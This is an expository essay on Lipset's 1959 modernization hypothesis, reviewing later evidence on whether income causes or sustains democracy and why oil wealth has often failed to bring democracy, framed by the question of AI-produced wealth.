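# Lipset's modernization hypothesis and whether wealth produced by AI would still favor democracy

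## What Lipset claimed and why he thought wealth helps democracy

Most rich countries are democracies and most poor ones are not. In 1999, according to *Democracy, Development and the International System*, 94 percent of countries with an income above $10,000 a head (in 1996 dollars) held free and competitive elections, against 18 percent of those below $2,000. It is less clear whether it matters how a country makes its wealth and who earns it. In *New Insights Relationship Between Democracy and Wealth*, the Council on Foreign Relations gives Singapore and the oil states of the Persian Gulf as exceptions, and a country where AI did most of the work might be another.

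The modernization hypothesis holds that economic development makes a country more likely to become or remain a democracy, meaning a country whose voters choose governments in contested elections that the government can lose. The idea goes back to Aristotle, but its modern form comes from the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, whose *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959) tried to test it on data. The hypothesis covers both the emergence of democracy, when a dictatorship becomes a democracy, and its survival, when an existing democracy does not break down. Later writers usually credit Lipset with both claims. *Income and Democracy* (2009) attributes to him the view that modernization both created and consolidated democracy, as does *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz and colleagues, 2025). But in his central sentence, Lipset wrote only that the richer a nation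 is, the better its chances of *sustaining* democracy.

### The 1959 comparison

Lipset sorted 48 countries into two groups within each of two regions, using a different test for each region. A European or English-speaking country counted as a stable democracy if it had been democratic without a break since the First World War and no fascist or communist party had won 20 percent of the vote in the previous 25 years. Thirteen countries passed. France, Italy and Finland did not, so Lipset grouped them with Franco's Spain and communist Bulgaria. A Latin American country needed only to have had more or less free elections for most of the period since the war. Seven passed, including Mexico, although Lipset knew that the governing party there counted the ballots.

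Lipset's criteria class Italy as "less democratic" and Mexico as "more democratic," which is odd if the aim is to compare political systems across the world. Lipset thought the exact dividing line unimportant so long as the great majority of cases fell clearly on one side or the other. That is a fair defense of comparisons within each region, which are the ones he relied on. But the European test measures how long a democracy has lasted as much as whether the country has one, so the European half of the evidence is more about whether democracies survive than whether they emerge.

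He then compared the groups on fifteen indicators, most of them from United Nations statistics: six of wealth (income, doctors, cars, telephones, radios, newspapers), two of industry, four of schooling and three of urban life. On every one of them the more democratic group in each region had the better average. Four of the fifteen, from Lipset's tables, give the picture:

| Group | Income per head (US$) | Employed men in farming (%) | Literate (%) | Living in places of 20,000 or more (%) |
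|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and English-speaking: stable democracies | 695 | 21 | 96 | 43 |
| Europe and English-speaking: unstable democracies and dictatorships | 308 | 41 | 85 | 24 |
| Latin America: democracies and unstable dictatorships | 171 | 52 | 74 | 28 |
| Latin America: stable dictatorships | 119 | 67 | 46 | 17 |

The averages hide a good deal of overlap between the more and less democratic groups. The overlap in income was small in Europe, where the poorest stable democracy had $420 a head and the richest country in the other group had $482. In Latin America, the richest stable dictatorship had $331 a head, almost as much as the richest country in the democratic group, which had $346. The less democratic European countries were on average nearly twice as rich as the more democratic Latin American ones, so no single income level in these figures separates democracies from dictatorships,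 and something about the region also mattered. *Level of Development and Democracy*, which followed Latin America from 1945 to 1996, found that development was a weak predictor of regime type there. Lipset warned that the underlying data varied widely in accuracy, and based his case on how large the gaps were and on their all running in the same direction.

### How wealth was supposed to work

A correlation of this kind needs a story about people, and Lipset had several.

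Lipset had the most evidence for education. He argued that schooling widens people's outlook, helps them see why tolerance is necessary, and makes them less receptive to extremist doctrines. In surveys from several countries about tolerating opposition, ethnic minorities, and multi-party versus one-party rule, education predicted democratic answers better than income or occupation did. Lipset recognized that if education matters that much for individuals, national levels of schooling should track democracy more closely than they do. Germany and France were among the best-educated countries in Europe, but that had not made their democracies stable. He concluded that a high level of education is close to necessary for democracy but clearly not sufficient. Of the Latin American countries where more than half the population could not read, only Brazil was in the more democratic group.

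Lipset also argued that wealth changes the class structure. In a poor society, the structure resembles a tall pyramid, with most people at the bottom. As the society develops, the middle class grows and the pyramid becomes a diamond. A large middle class moderates conflict because it can support moderate, democratic parties and penalize extremist ones.

Development also changes workers' politics. People with rising incomes, some security and some schooling can think further ahead, so gradual reform makes sense to them in a way it cannot to the destitute. They also meet more people unlike themselves. Lipset's example was working-class Catholics in postwar Germany, whose religion pulled them toward the Christian Democrats and whose class pulled them toward the Social Democrats. They would probably vote for the Christian Democrats, but they were far more tolerant of the Social Democrats than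 the average middle-class Catholic was. Miners, lumbermen and fishermen, who lived mostly among others in the same trade, lacked these cross-pressures and tended to vote for the far left. Those trades employ a shrinking share of the workforce as a country develops.

Lipset also argued that wealth can lower the stakes of elections. Democracy requires the losers of an election to hand over power, and they will do so more readily if they have little to lose by it. Lipset gave two conditions under which this attitude can grow. One is that the country is rich enough that some redistribution makes little difference to those who pay for it. The other is that the government has little power over the life chances of the most powerful groups. If those groups stand to lose a lot by losing office, they will take drastic measures to keep it. The second condition isn't really about wealth, and a very rich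 country could fail it badly if most of its wealth passed through the government's hands.

Finally, Lipset expected voluntary associations to multiply with income and leisure. These include unions, clubs, churches, professional bodies and any other organizations that do not depend on the state. They keep the state, or any single private power, from dominating all political resources. They also spread opposition ideas and train people in politics. This is the weakest part of his argument. In a footnote, he cited surveys in the United States, Britain, Sweden, France and Germany, which found that between 40 and 50 percent of adults belonged to some association. The rate was no lower in the two less stable democracies. He conceded that this seemed to challenge the proposition, though the surveys had used categories that were hard to compare.

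In Lipset's argument, only the first of the two conditions about stakes depends on wealth itself. The rest depends on what usually comes with wealth when a country industrializes: schools, wages, a middle class, and organizations with their own money. Hoffmann-Lange (2009), in *Seymour Martin Lipset*, a study of his thought, also reads him this way, and identifies formal education and a more equal distribution of income as the factors that mattered. She discusses two later scholars who took this view further. Larry Diamond proposed in 1992 that the thesis should refer to how well-to-do a country's *people* are on average, rather than how well-to-do the nation is. Tatu Vanhanen argued that the underlying cause is the spread of power resources (knowledge, property, varied occupations) among many people, and that economic development matters because it usually produces that spread. If they are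 right, wealth that arrives without schooling, wages or dispersed property should do much less for democracy than the averages of 1959 suggest.

### Germany, and the limits of the claim

Lipset argued that economic development supports democracy but does not guarantee it, and he expected exceptions. Critics have often read him as saying that growth produces democracy, but near the end of the article he wrote that his findings do not justify "the optimistic liberal's hope" that more wealth, more education and a larger middle class will necessarily spread democracy or make it stable.

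Germany was the exception Lipset worked hardest to explain. It had industry, cities, wealth and an advanced school system, yet it became a dictatorship in 1933. Lipset argued that a democracy also needs legitimacy, a general belief that its institutions are the right ones for the society. He distinguished this from effectiveness, which is how well a government does what most people, and powerful groups such as the army, expect of it. A legitimate democracy can survive a period of failure, but one that people tolerate only because it works is in danger as soon as it stops working. When government performance collapsed in many countries at once in the 1930s, those with high legitimacy stayed democratic, while Germany, Austria and Spain did not.

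The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, had little legitimacy partly because much of the army, the civil service and the aristocracy rejected its symbols and values, however well it performed. The earlier exclusion of workers also contributed. Prussia denied workers an equal vote until the revolution of 1918, and the socialist movement there kept to revolutionary Marxism. In southern Germany, where workers gained full political rights in the late nineteenth century, a reformist and democratic socialism prevailed. The Marxists' revolutionary talk frightened the middle classes, who thought a socialist victory would destroy them.

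The contrast between north and south is the best part of this explanation, because it compares regions of one country and does not depend on knowing how Weimar ended. Elsewhere, Lipset comes close to using "legitimacy" as a label for whatever the surviving democracies had. He took the wide support for France's collaborationist regime after the defeat of 1940 as conclusive proof that French democracy had lacked legitimacy, but that evidence comes from after the collapse that the lack of legitimacy is supposed to explain.

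Germany also fits the mechanisms poorly. Lipset noted that the typical Nazi was a self-employed person in a small town or rural district, and that Berlin never gave the party more than 25 percent in a free election. The Berlin figure fits his views on urban life, but his description of the typical Nazi conflicts with his views on the middle class, since self-employed people in small towns are a large part of what is ordinarily called the middle class. It seems that property owners moderate politics when they feel reasonably safe, but that a frightened middle class can do the opposite. On schooling, Lipset cited the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1916 that German education aimed more at discipline and subordination than at personal development, so what schools teach may matter as well as how many people attend them.

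Lipset also warned about rapid development, because the dislocation it brings worried him more than poverty itself. He thought that crises of legitimacy occur while a society's structure is changing, if new groups cannot enter politics as soon as they have demands to make, or if the change threatens the standing of the old conservative institutions. By his count, ten of the twelve stable democracies of Europe and the English-speaking world were monarchies. He called this correlation "rather ludicrous" but explained that where the crown survived, the aristocracy and the church could reconcile themselves to mass voting. He also thought uneven change was risky, and took the example of Egypt from the sociologist Daniel Lerner. Egypt was twice as urbanized as Turkey but only half as literate, and its cities had filled with uprooted people who could not read and whom extremists could easily mobilize.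 In Turkey, literacy, urbanization and voting had risen together, and elections at that time decided who held power.

### The 1994 restatement

Lipset returned to the subject in his August 1993 presidential address to the American Sociological Association, published as *The Social Requisites of Democracy Revisited* (1994). Dozens of countries had become democracies in the meantime, many of them during an economic crisis. Lipset urged considerable caution about their prospects because new democracies start out with little legitimacy. He also gave economics less weight than before, concluding that cultural factors "appear even more important than economic ones," according to the Stanford University News Service's *Waves of democracy often get reversed, Lipset reminds social scientists*.

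Lipset also wrote in the address that the fewer economic resources the state can directly control, "the greater the possibilities for ..." As Hoffmann-Lange explains, if the political elite runs the economy, holding power becomes the only route to status and riches, and corruption follows. Lipset thought the early United States had been lucky in this respect, because its elites drew their advantages from land and other possessions and did not need a powerful state to provide them. His proposition about state control restates the second of his 1959 conditions about stakes as a general rule. It also complicates the modernization hypothesis, since a country can grow richer while its government gains more direct control over that wealth, most obviously through oil.

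### A correlation at one point in time

The 1959 tables compare different countries in roughly the same years, so even if every number is correct, at least three explanations fit them equally well. Development may support democracy, as Lipset believed. Democracy may instead encourage development, which Lipset partly allowed for when he wrote that a "premature" democracy that survives does so partly by promoting literacy and independent associations. Or some older cause may have produced both. Lipset discussed Max Weber's view that capitalism and democracy grew out of one set of historical conditions in northwestern Europe, including Protestantism, a strong class of townspeople and gradual political change, and that this combination might never recur.

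The dates make matters worse, because the income figures are for 1949, while the political record they are supposed to explain begins after the First World War. In Germany at least, some of the poverty in the table was the result of politics, since its dictatorship had started the war that ruined the country. To tell these accounts apart, one has to follow the same countries over decades and see whether wealth or democracy came first.

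## Does rising income cause democracy?

In *Modernization* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied the emergence of democracy separately from its survival to see whether wealth or democracy came first. They followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, classed each as a democracy or a dictatorship every year, and counted how often regimes changed at each level of income. They left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil.

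### Survival without emergence

| Income per head (1985 US$) | Dictatorships becoming democracies, per year | Democracies failing, per year | Years of dictatorship observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% | 915 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% | 727 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 290 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 186 |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% | 122 |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% | 78 |
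| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 32 |
| Above 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% | 30 |

A democracy in the poorest group had an expected life of eight years, and one in the next group about eighteen. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before a military junta took over. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that income and none failed, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones did.

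Przeworski and Limongi argued that this difference in survival is enough to produce Lipset's correlation. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 2 percent of dictatorships become democracies each year, whatever their income, and that 5 percent of democracies fail each year in poor countries but only 0.1 percent in rich ones. The share of countries that are democracies, D, settles where as many countries enter democracy each year as leave it. In poor countries, this means 0.02 × (1 − D) = 0.05 × D, so D = 0.02 / 0.07, or about 29 percent. In rich countries, D = 0.02 / 0.021, or about 95 percent. Wealth and democracy end up strongly correlated, even though wealth does not make dictatorships more likely to become democracies.

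In the real data, transitions to democracy became more common as dictatorships grew richer, up to about $6,000 per person. Przeworski and Limongi gave this little weight, partly because they could find no income at which a dictatorship reliably falls. Spain, Taiwan and East Germany stayed dictatorships long after passing $4,115, the income at which a country had an even chance of being a democracy, while Brazil and Portugal became democracies near that income. They also pointed out that a higher transition rate barely affects the final share of democracies. In the example, tripling the rate in rich countries from 2 to 6 percent raises that share only from 95 to 98 percent.

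But the transition rate greatly affects how long the process takes. At 2 percent a year, a group of rich dictatorships takes about 33 years to get halfway to its final share of democracies, compared with about 11 years at 6 percent.

Przeworski and Limongi suggested that wealth protects a democracy because, although whoever wins a fight for dictatorship gets all of the national income instead of a share, the extra money matters less to people who are already well off. Schooling also helped democracies survive, but income had a separate and much stronger effect. Contrary to Lipset's worry about rapid growth, democracies failed at a rate of 1.6 percent a year when incomes were rising, compared with 5.2 percent when they were falling, and the rate was even lower when growth exceeded 5 percent.

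### The threshold since 1990

In Good Authority's *Why Turkey’s authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016), the political scientist Jason Brownlee compared later democratic breakdowns with Argentina's 1975 income per person, which was $8,043 in 2005 dollars. That threshold had held for 25 years, since democracies that failed in places such as Mali and Russia were poorer, but Turkey looked likely to become the first exception. Its income had already reached $8,300 when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister in 2003, and Larry Diamond dates the breakdown of its democracy to 2014. Thailand's case is less clear. Its army overthrew elected governments in 2006 and 2014 at incomes near the threshold, so whether it counts as an exception depends partly on which income series one uses.

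When democracy has weakened in much richer countries, it has usually eroded rather than collapsed. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021) lists Poland, Hungary, Greece, Spain and the United States as the liberal democracies whose quality fell most between 2000 and 2017. A country can decline in this way and still have a government that can lose an election, though raters have disagreed about whether Hungary under Viktor Orbán still met that standard. In Democracy Paradox's *Jason Brownlee Believes We Underestimate Democratic Resilience* (2022), Brownlee argued that quality had slipped within democracies worldwide, but the number meeting the basic standard had not fallen.

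Przeworski and Limongi's data come from a period when coups were common, whereas elected leaders now end more democracies than armies do. In Treisman's statistical models, which use data up to about 2020, higher income was associated with a lower risk of both kinds of breakdown on two of his three measures of democracy. On one of those measures, a doubling of income was associated with about a one-third lower risk of breakdown. The association disappeared when he controlled for inequality, oil income and the state's administrative capacity, but capacity tracks income so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Rich democracies may last because they have competent states.

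Researchers also disagree somewhat about inequality. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, found that even wealthy, long-established democracies are vulnerable to erosion if they are highly unequal. Treisman found no link between inequality and outright breakdown, but inequality might contribute to erosion without often ending a democracy.

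So the threshold is no longer a law, but breakdown above it remains rare.

### Transitions before 1950, and the need for a trigger

The argument that rising income does not help democracies emerge depends heavily on starting the data in 1950. Boix and Stokes (2003) pointed out in *Endogenous Democratization* that 17 of the 20 countries that entered the data with more than $4,000 a head were already democracies by then. If development had made them democratic earlier, a study that begins in 1950 would miss the effect. It would also find few rich dictatorships, and those would be unusually resistant to democratization. The last row of the table is based on a single transition in 30 years of dictatorship.

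Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850, counting a country as a democracy if it had free elections, an accountable executive and the vote for at least half of its men. Before 1925, the yearly chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy was under 5 percent at an income of $1,000 per person and more than 20 percent at $3,500. They found no clear effect of income between 1925 and 1944, and a positive but modest one after 1945.

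Boix and Stokes also objected to the theory. If rich people have less to gain from fighting over the whole national income, a dictator should be more willing to hold elections, and an elected party more willing to respect them. They modeled both situations as formal games and found that, under the same assumptions, growth favors democracy in each. It is hard to see why wealth would help democracies survive but have no effect on dictatorships.

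Their evidence also has a weakness. For the years before 1950, they had data on income but on few of the other variables that might matter, and they were still comparing richer countries with poorer ones. Northwestern Europe could have had some older advantage that made it both rich and democratic. The weak results for 1925 to 1944 also suggest that the effect of income depends on the period. Boix later argued in *Democracy, Development and the International System* that the effect shrinks at high incomes and varies with the international order of the time.

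In *Economic Development and Democracy* (2019), a review of the debate, the political scientist Daniel Treisman explains the unevenness differently. He proposes that development only predisposes a dictatorship to democracy, and that something else has to trigger the change. The trigger is usually a change of leader, whether through death, defeat in war or an economic crisis. In Indonesia, one of his examples, income tripled under Suharto, whose rule looked secure in 1996. Two years later an economic shock and street protests forced him out, and the country became a democracy.

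If triggers are rare, income should predict little about next year and much more about the next two decades. Treisman tested this on data going back to 1820. A dictatorship with an income of $10,000 per person was 1.5 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to introduce competitive elections within a year, and 69 points more likely to do so within twenty years. For full liberal democracy, the twenty-year difference was 23 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because the twenty-year comparison rests on about 300 observations, and the same method applied to democratic survival gives some impossible effects of more than 100 points. But income predicts more over longer periods with all five of his measures of democracy.

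If a theory allows for long delays, almost any rich dictatorship can be explained by saying that the trigger hasn't come yet. But Treisman's version also predicts that income should matter more in periods when many dictators lose power. He found this in the first two waves of democratization, though less so in the third, when poor countries such as Haiti and Pakistan democratized along with richer ones. The theory also explains why growth and income can have opposite effects. Fast growth makes a dictator popular and raises government revenue, but it also creates a richer society that is harder to rule once that dictator is gone.

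### Comparing each country with itself

The most serious challenge to Lipset came from the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared in *Income and Democracy*. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of income. The paper therefore tests whether countries like Colombia become more democratic as they become richer. It uses country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time and so remove the influence of anything constant about it, such as its geography or colonial past.

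Acemoglu and his co-authors measured democracy with ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For every fifth year from 1960 to 2000, they estimated an equation of this form:

democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log income five years ago + country effect + period effect + error

The coefficient γ measures the effect of income, and the period effect absorbs changes common to all countries. Without the country effects, γ was 0.072, so a 10 percent rise in income went with a rise of less than 0.007 in the democracy score. Adding the country effects reduced γ to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

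The same pattern appears in the survival of democracies. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2007) confirmed in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* that democracies poorer than the world average suffer more coups, but found that democracies do not suffer more coups when they are poorer than *their own* average over time. So even the protective effect of wealth that Przeworski and Limongi found could be due to other characteristics of the countries that become rich, rather than to wealth itself.

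Fixed effects don't control for causes that change over time, so the economists also used instruments, which are variables that affect a country's income and can affect its democracy only through income. One was the country's savings rate in an earlier period, and the other was the incomes of its trading partners, weighted by how much it traded with each. The economists found no sign with either instrument that income raises democracy. Both instruments are open to doubt, since people may save less when they expect political upheaval, and democratic trading partners might spread democracy directly. The economists checked for the most likely of these problems and found no evidence of them.

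Democracy could also cause income to rise. Acemoglu, Robinson and others argued in 2019 that democracy raises growth, although Boix had earlier found that income predicts later democratization but democracy does not predict later growth. If democracy does raise growth, that effect accounts for part of the raw correlation between income and democracy. It would also push the fixed-effects estimate of γ upward, so it cannot explain why that estimate is close to zero.

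"Income and Democracy," a 2008 paper by Daron Acemoglu and three other economists, argues that rich countries are mostly democratic because countries set out on different paths at critical moments over the past 500 years, and these paths led to both wealth and democracy or to neither. In Peru and Bolivia, colonizers ruled large indigenous populations through forced labor, and the landed estates that followed held back both industry and representative government. In the northeastern United States, settlers on small farms developed representative institutions, which let new businesses challenge established ones. Countries whose incomes grew most since 1500 did become more democratic, but the link shrank by about two thirds once the economists accounted for early political institutions, date of independence and religion. Among former colonies, it disappeared when they also accounted for population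 density before colonization.

### What a null result can hide

A result of zero can mean that income has no effect, or that the method could not detect one. Country fixed effects use only the changes within each country, which are smaller than the differences between countries and more distorted by errors in the income data. The basic estimate is 0.010, and two standard errors either side of it gives a range of −0.06 to 0.08, which includes the original 0.072. Some of the economists' other postwar estimates rule out the original figure, but several do not, and neither does their test over 1875 to 2000. That test covers only 25 countries at 25-year intervals, and its margin of error includes the effect they found without country fixed effects.

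The postwar panel is also short, and many rich countries in it already had the top democracy score, so growth could not raise their scores. Benhabib, Corvalan and Spiegel used newer income data and a method designed for scores with a ceiling and a floor, and found that income has a positive effect even with country fixed effects. Treisman's twenty-year estimates also include country fixed effects, so his results differ from the economists' because he used a longer period and counted transitions, not because he ignored lasting differences between countries.

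An average effect of zero may also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, reran the analysis on the economists' own data and let the effect differ between groups. Income had a positive effect in countries that had never been colonies and a negative one in former colonies, especially those where rulers had faced few constraints early on. Debowicz et al. divided countries by income instead and found that rising income reduces political liberties in poor countries but increases them in rich ones. They attribute the reduction to people in poor countries giving up time for political activism to work more when wages rise. The two studies divide countries differently, but both are evidence against a single effect that holds everywhere.

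The 500-year account also has problems. Treisman calculated that the death rates of early European settlers, which supposedly shaped colonial institutions, explain less than a tenth of the variation in democracy among former colonies today. Settlers died at high rates in Panama and Indonesia, but both have been democracies for decades. If countries' political paths were set centuries ago, it is also hard to explain why so many became democracies in the late twentieth century.

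### Why a ruling elite would share power

If income does not bring dictatorships down, their rulers must give up power for some other reason. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) set out a theory based on bargaining in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on the origins of dictatorship and democracy. In their theory, a rich elite governs a poorer majority that wants some of its wealth. The majority usually has little power to take it, because a revolt needs many people to act together. Occasionally a war or an economic crisis makes revolt possible, and both sides know that the opportunity will pass.

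The elite can respond with force, but that may be costly or fail. It can also offer money, but one year of payments is worth less to the majority than the lasting gains from a revolution, so the elite has to promise redistribution in later years as well. The majority has no reason to believe this promise, because the elite will still be in charge after the danger has passed and will no longer have a reason to pay. Leventoglu (2014), who builds on an earlier version of the model, identifies this inability to commit as the main source of regime change. Extending the vote solves this problem by letting the majority set taxes itself instead of relying on the elite's promise.

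Suppose a revolution would give the majority an income of 60 a year, after allowing for the damage. Under elite rule, the majority gets 70 in years when it can threaten revolt and 40 in all other years. If it can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, its average income under elite rule would be 43, so it revolts unless the elite offers something better, such as democracy at 65 a year. If it can threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, the average would be 67, and the elite could keep power by paying. An occasional threat is therefore more likely to lead to democracy than a constant one, a surprising result that follows directly from the commitment problem.

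In a democracy the problem is reversed, because the majority cannot credibly promise the rich that taxes will stay low. If the rich expect to lose a lot, they may support a coup while they still can.

In this theory, democracy depends on how much the two sides stand to win or lose, how costly repression is, and whether ordinary people can make a credible threat. National income plays no direct part. Cervellati and colleagues note that the theory even implies that a *fall* in income can open the way to democracy, because people then have less to lose by revolting.

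The history only partly fits this theory. Treisman objects that many dictatorships have redistributed heavily, that democracy has often not led to higher taxes on the rich, and that the rulers who gave way were often juntas or discredited parties rather than a wealthy class. By his count, mistakes by those in power prompted about two thirds of all transitions to democracy. This is good evidence against the idea that elites and majorities mainly fight over taxes. It is weaker evidence against the commitment problem as an explanation, since that problem would also arise if people wanted protection from arrest or a share of government jobs.

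### Where the evidence has settled

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that richer countries are more often democratic, that democracies rarely break down in rich countries, and that no level of income guarantees a transition to democracy. They also agree that a few years of growth do little to bring democracy about. They disagree about whether wealth itself keeps democracies from breaking down. Evidence from longer historical periods suggests that development makes transitions to democracy more likely over decades, but the size of the effect is uncertain and probably differs between countries.

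The most recent reanalysis of several influential studies suggests that researchers may have been measuring the wrong thing. *Income, Democracy, and Growth* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2025) separates a country's income from the timing of its transition from stagnation to sustained growth. It finds that this transition, rather than higher income itself, makes democratization more likely, and that democracy brings larger economic benefits if it comes after the transition. In its model, sustained growth builds up productive resources such as people's skills, which reduces the conflict of interest between the elite and everyone else and so weakens the elite's resistance to democracy.

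## Why oil wealth has often not brought democracy

A country can also grow rich by selling oil, which takes few workers to produce. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross saw no sound reason for Przeworski and Limongi to exclude oil-rich countries from their analysis. These countries are especially useful for testing whether it matters how a country earns its income.

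Economists call much of that income rent, meaning income from controlling a scarce asset beyond what is needed to keep the asset in use. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to produce, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the other $60 is rent. Hussein Mahdavy, in a 1970 study of Iran, used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), a volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. He required that the state receive the rents directly and that, in a phrase Ross quotes, "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent," while everyone else only distributes or spends it. A country that exports coffee would not normally qualify, because coffee yields little rent and employs many people, and the income goes to private growers and traders.

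### Ross's comparison of 113 countries

Specialists on the Middle East had long argued that oil kept the region's governments authoritarian. But almost every government there was authoritarian, with or without much oil, so the region alone could not settle the matter. Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10, mainly by how countries chose their leaders and limited their power, and measured oil by fuel exports as a percentage of national output (GDP). Leaving out the constant and the effects of particular years, his main estimate was:

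democracy now = 0.25 × democracy − 0.035 × oil exports − 0.046 × mineral exports + 0.92 × log income − 0.018 × Muslim share of population + 1.47 if a Western-style industrial country

The explanatory variables are measured five years before the democracy score. In 1995, fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP in Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola. Oil exports at that level lowered the democracy score by about 1.5 points, and income would have to rise roughly fivefold to offset the loss.

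New oil also raises income, so its net effect depends on how rich the country already is. For a hypothetical country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's equation predicts a net loss of 0.93 points after five years if income was $800 a head beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. As Beblawi's definition would suggest, exports of food and other farm products did not have the harmful effect of oil and minerals.

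The estimate is less solid than it looks. When Ross allowed for regional differences, the effect of oil fell by about 40 percent, and being in the Middle East lowered a country's score by 3.65 points, more than twice the effect of Kuwait's oil. He also reported in a footnote that oil was not statistically significant with country fixed effects. His evidence, like Lipset's, therefore comes largely from comparing different countries, though with far better controls. The measure of oil is also a problem. A country with few other industries will look heavily dependent on oil even if it has only a modest amount, and bad government may be why it lacks them.

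### Taxes, soldiers and jobs

Ross considered three ways in which oil could hold back democracy.

The best-known explanation is what Michael Ross called the rentier effect. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and prevent business and civic groups from becoming independent of it. Jill Crystal, for example, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. When Ross added a measure of how far governments relied on personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent. Greater reliance on taxes was associated with more democracy, but the link faded within two or three years. John Waterbury doubted that taxation led to demands for democracy in the Middle East, where he found it had provoked revolts but no pressure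 for democracy, even when taxes were heavy.

Oil money can also pay for repression. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s funded a larger army and a special presidential guard. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their militaries but did not have more soldiers, and that this spending explained only a small part of oil's effect on democracy.

The third mechanism matters most for Lipset's argument. Growth usually moves people into factories, offices and skilled trades, where employers and governments depend on their cooperation, but oil can raise national income without moving people into such work. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart cited Kuwait and Libya as evidence that wealth alone does not produce democracy.

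Ross's evidence for this is mixed. Three of his four measures of industrial and service employment were associated with more democracy, but the fourth, women in services, has a negative sign in his table. Secondary schooling, college enrollment and urbanization had no significant effect. Oil was associated with fewer men but more women in industry, so it was unclear whether oil reduced industrial employment. The employment data covered only about 76 countries, and in that smaller group oil had no significant effect on democracy, which left little effect for the mechanism to explain.

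A lack of schooling probably doesn't explain why oil wealth has often not brought democracy. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, followed countries that discovered major resources after 1950 and found that income and education rose while democratic institutions weakened. Ross suggested that this could happen because a government with oil revenue can pay for schools and clinics even if few people move into industrial and service jobs. This counts against Lipset's argument about education, which is easier to defend if schooling supports democracy partly because educated people usually have skills that others must pay for and organizations that the government does not fund.

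### Wealth that cannot move

Carles Boix proposed a different explanation in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), based on asset mobility, or how easily owners can move their wealth out of a government's reach. Suppose an elite earns 100 a year and could prevent democracy by spending 40 a year on repression. If it can move its capital abroad at a cost of 20, voters cannot tax it by much more than 20 before the capital leaves, so democracy costs the elite less than repression. An oil field cannot be moved, so voters could take 80 or 90, and the elite would choose to spend 40 on repression instead.

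In most oil states, the rulers have the most to lose, because they control the oil only while they hold office. Lipset made a similar point in 1994, when he warned about economic resources under the state's direct control.

But oil can also make democracy less frightening to the rich. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that if oil pays for public services, voters have less reason to tax private fortunes. This should matter most where private wealth is very unequal and much of it lies outside the oil industry, as in parts of Latin America. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Dunning found that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratize if they had oil. Boix's and Dunning's arguments are compatible, because oil raises the value of holding office but can also lower the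 taxes that private owners expect under democracy. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the people who could block democracy own the oil or other wealth.

### Two centuries of data, and a change in the 1970s

The strongest challenge to the resource curse, here the claim that resource wealth harms democracy, came from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data from 1800 to 2006 and country fixed effects, they found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income rose. They also examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45.

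This objection is serious because whatever made the Gulf monarchies authoritarian may be older than their oil. A ruler who is short of money or has driven out other investors may also pump more oil, in which case bad politics causes dependence on oil rather than the reverse.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and agreed that there was no strong evidence that oil harmed democracy before the 1970s, but argued that this was to be expected. No country produced even $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until Mexico did in 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters also kept most of the rent from oil produced outside the West. Governments took control of that rent in a wave of nationalizations that peaked between 1973 and 1976.

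From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. From 1980 to 2002, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as having oil. Andersen and Ross found a strong negative effect of oil in the later period even with country fixed effects, and the result did not depend on the exact year where they split the data.

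They also objected to the evidence from the 53 country histories. Most of those countries had become somewhat more democratic after acquiring resource wealth, but the rest of the world had democratized more. Counting the oil states that became more democratic cannot show whether they would have done so faster without oil.

The reply is convincing about the timing but less so about the reason. Oil prices rose steeply in 1973–74 and 1978–79, just as governments were taking over the industry, so it is hard to separate the effect of state ownership from the effect of larger oil rents. Asset mobility cannot explain the timing by itself either, because oil fields were just as immovable in 1950, although local rulers received less of the income then. The period after 1980 also includes the end of the Cold War, which brought down many dictatorships in Eastern Europe and Africa for reasons unrelated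 to oil.

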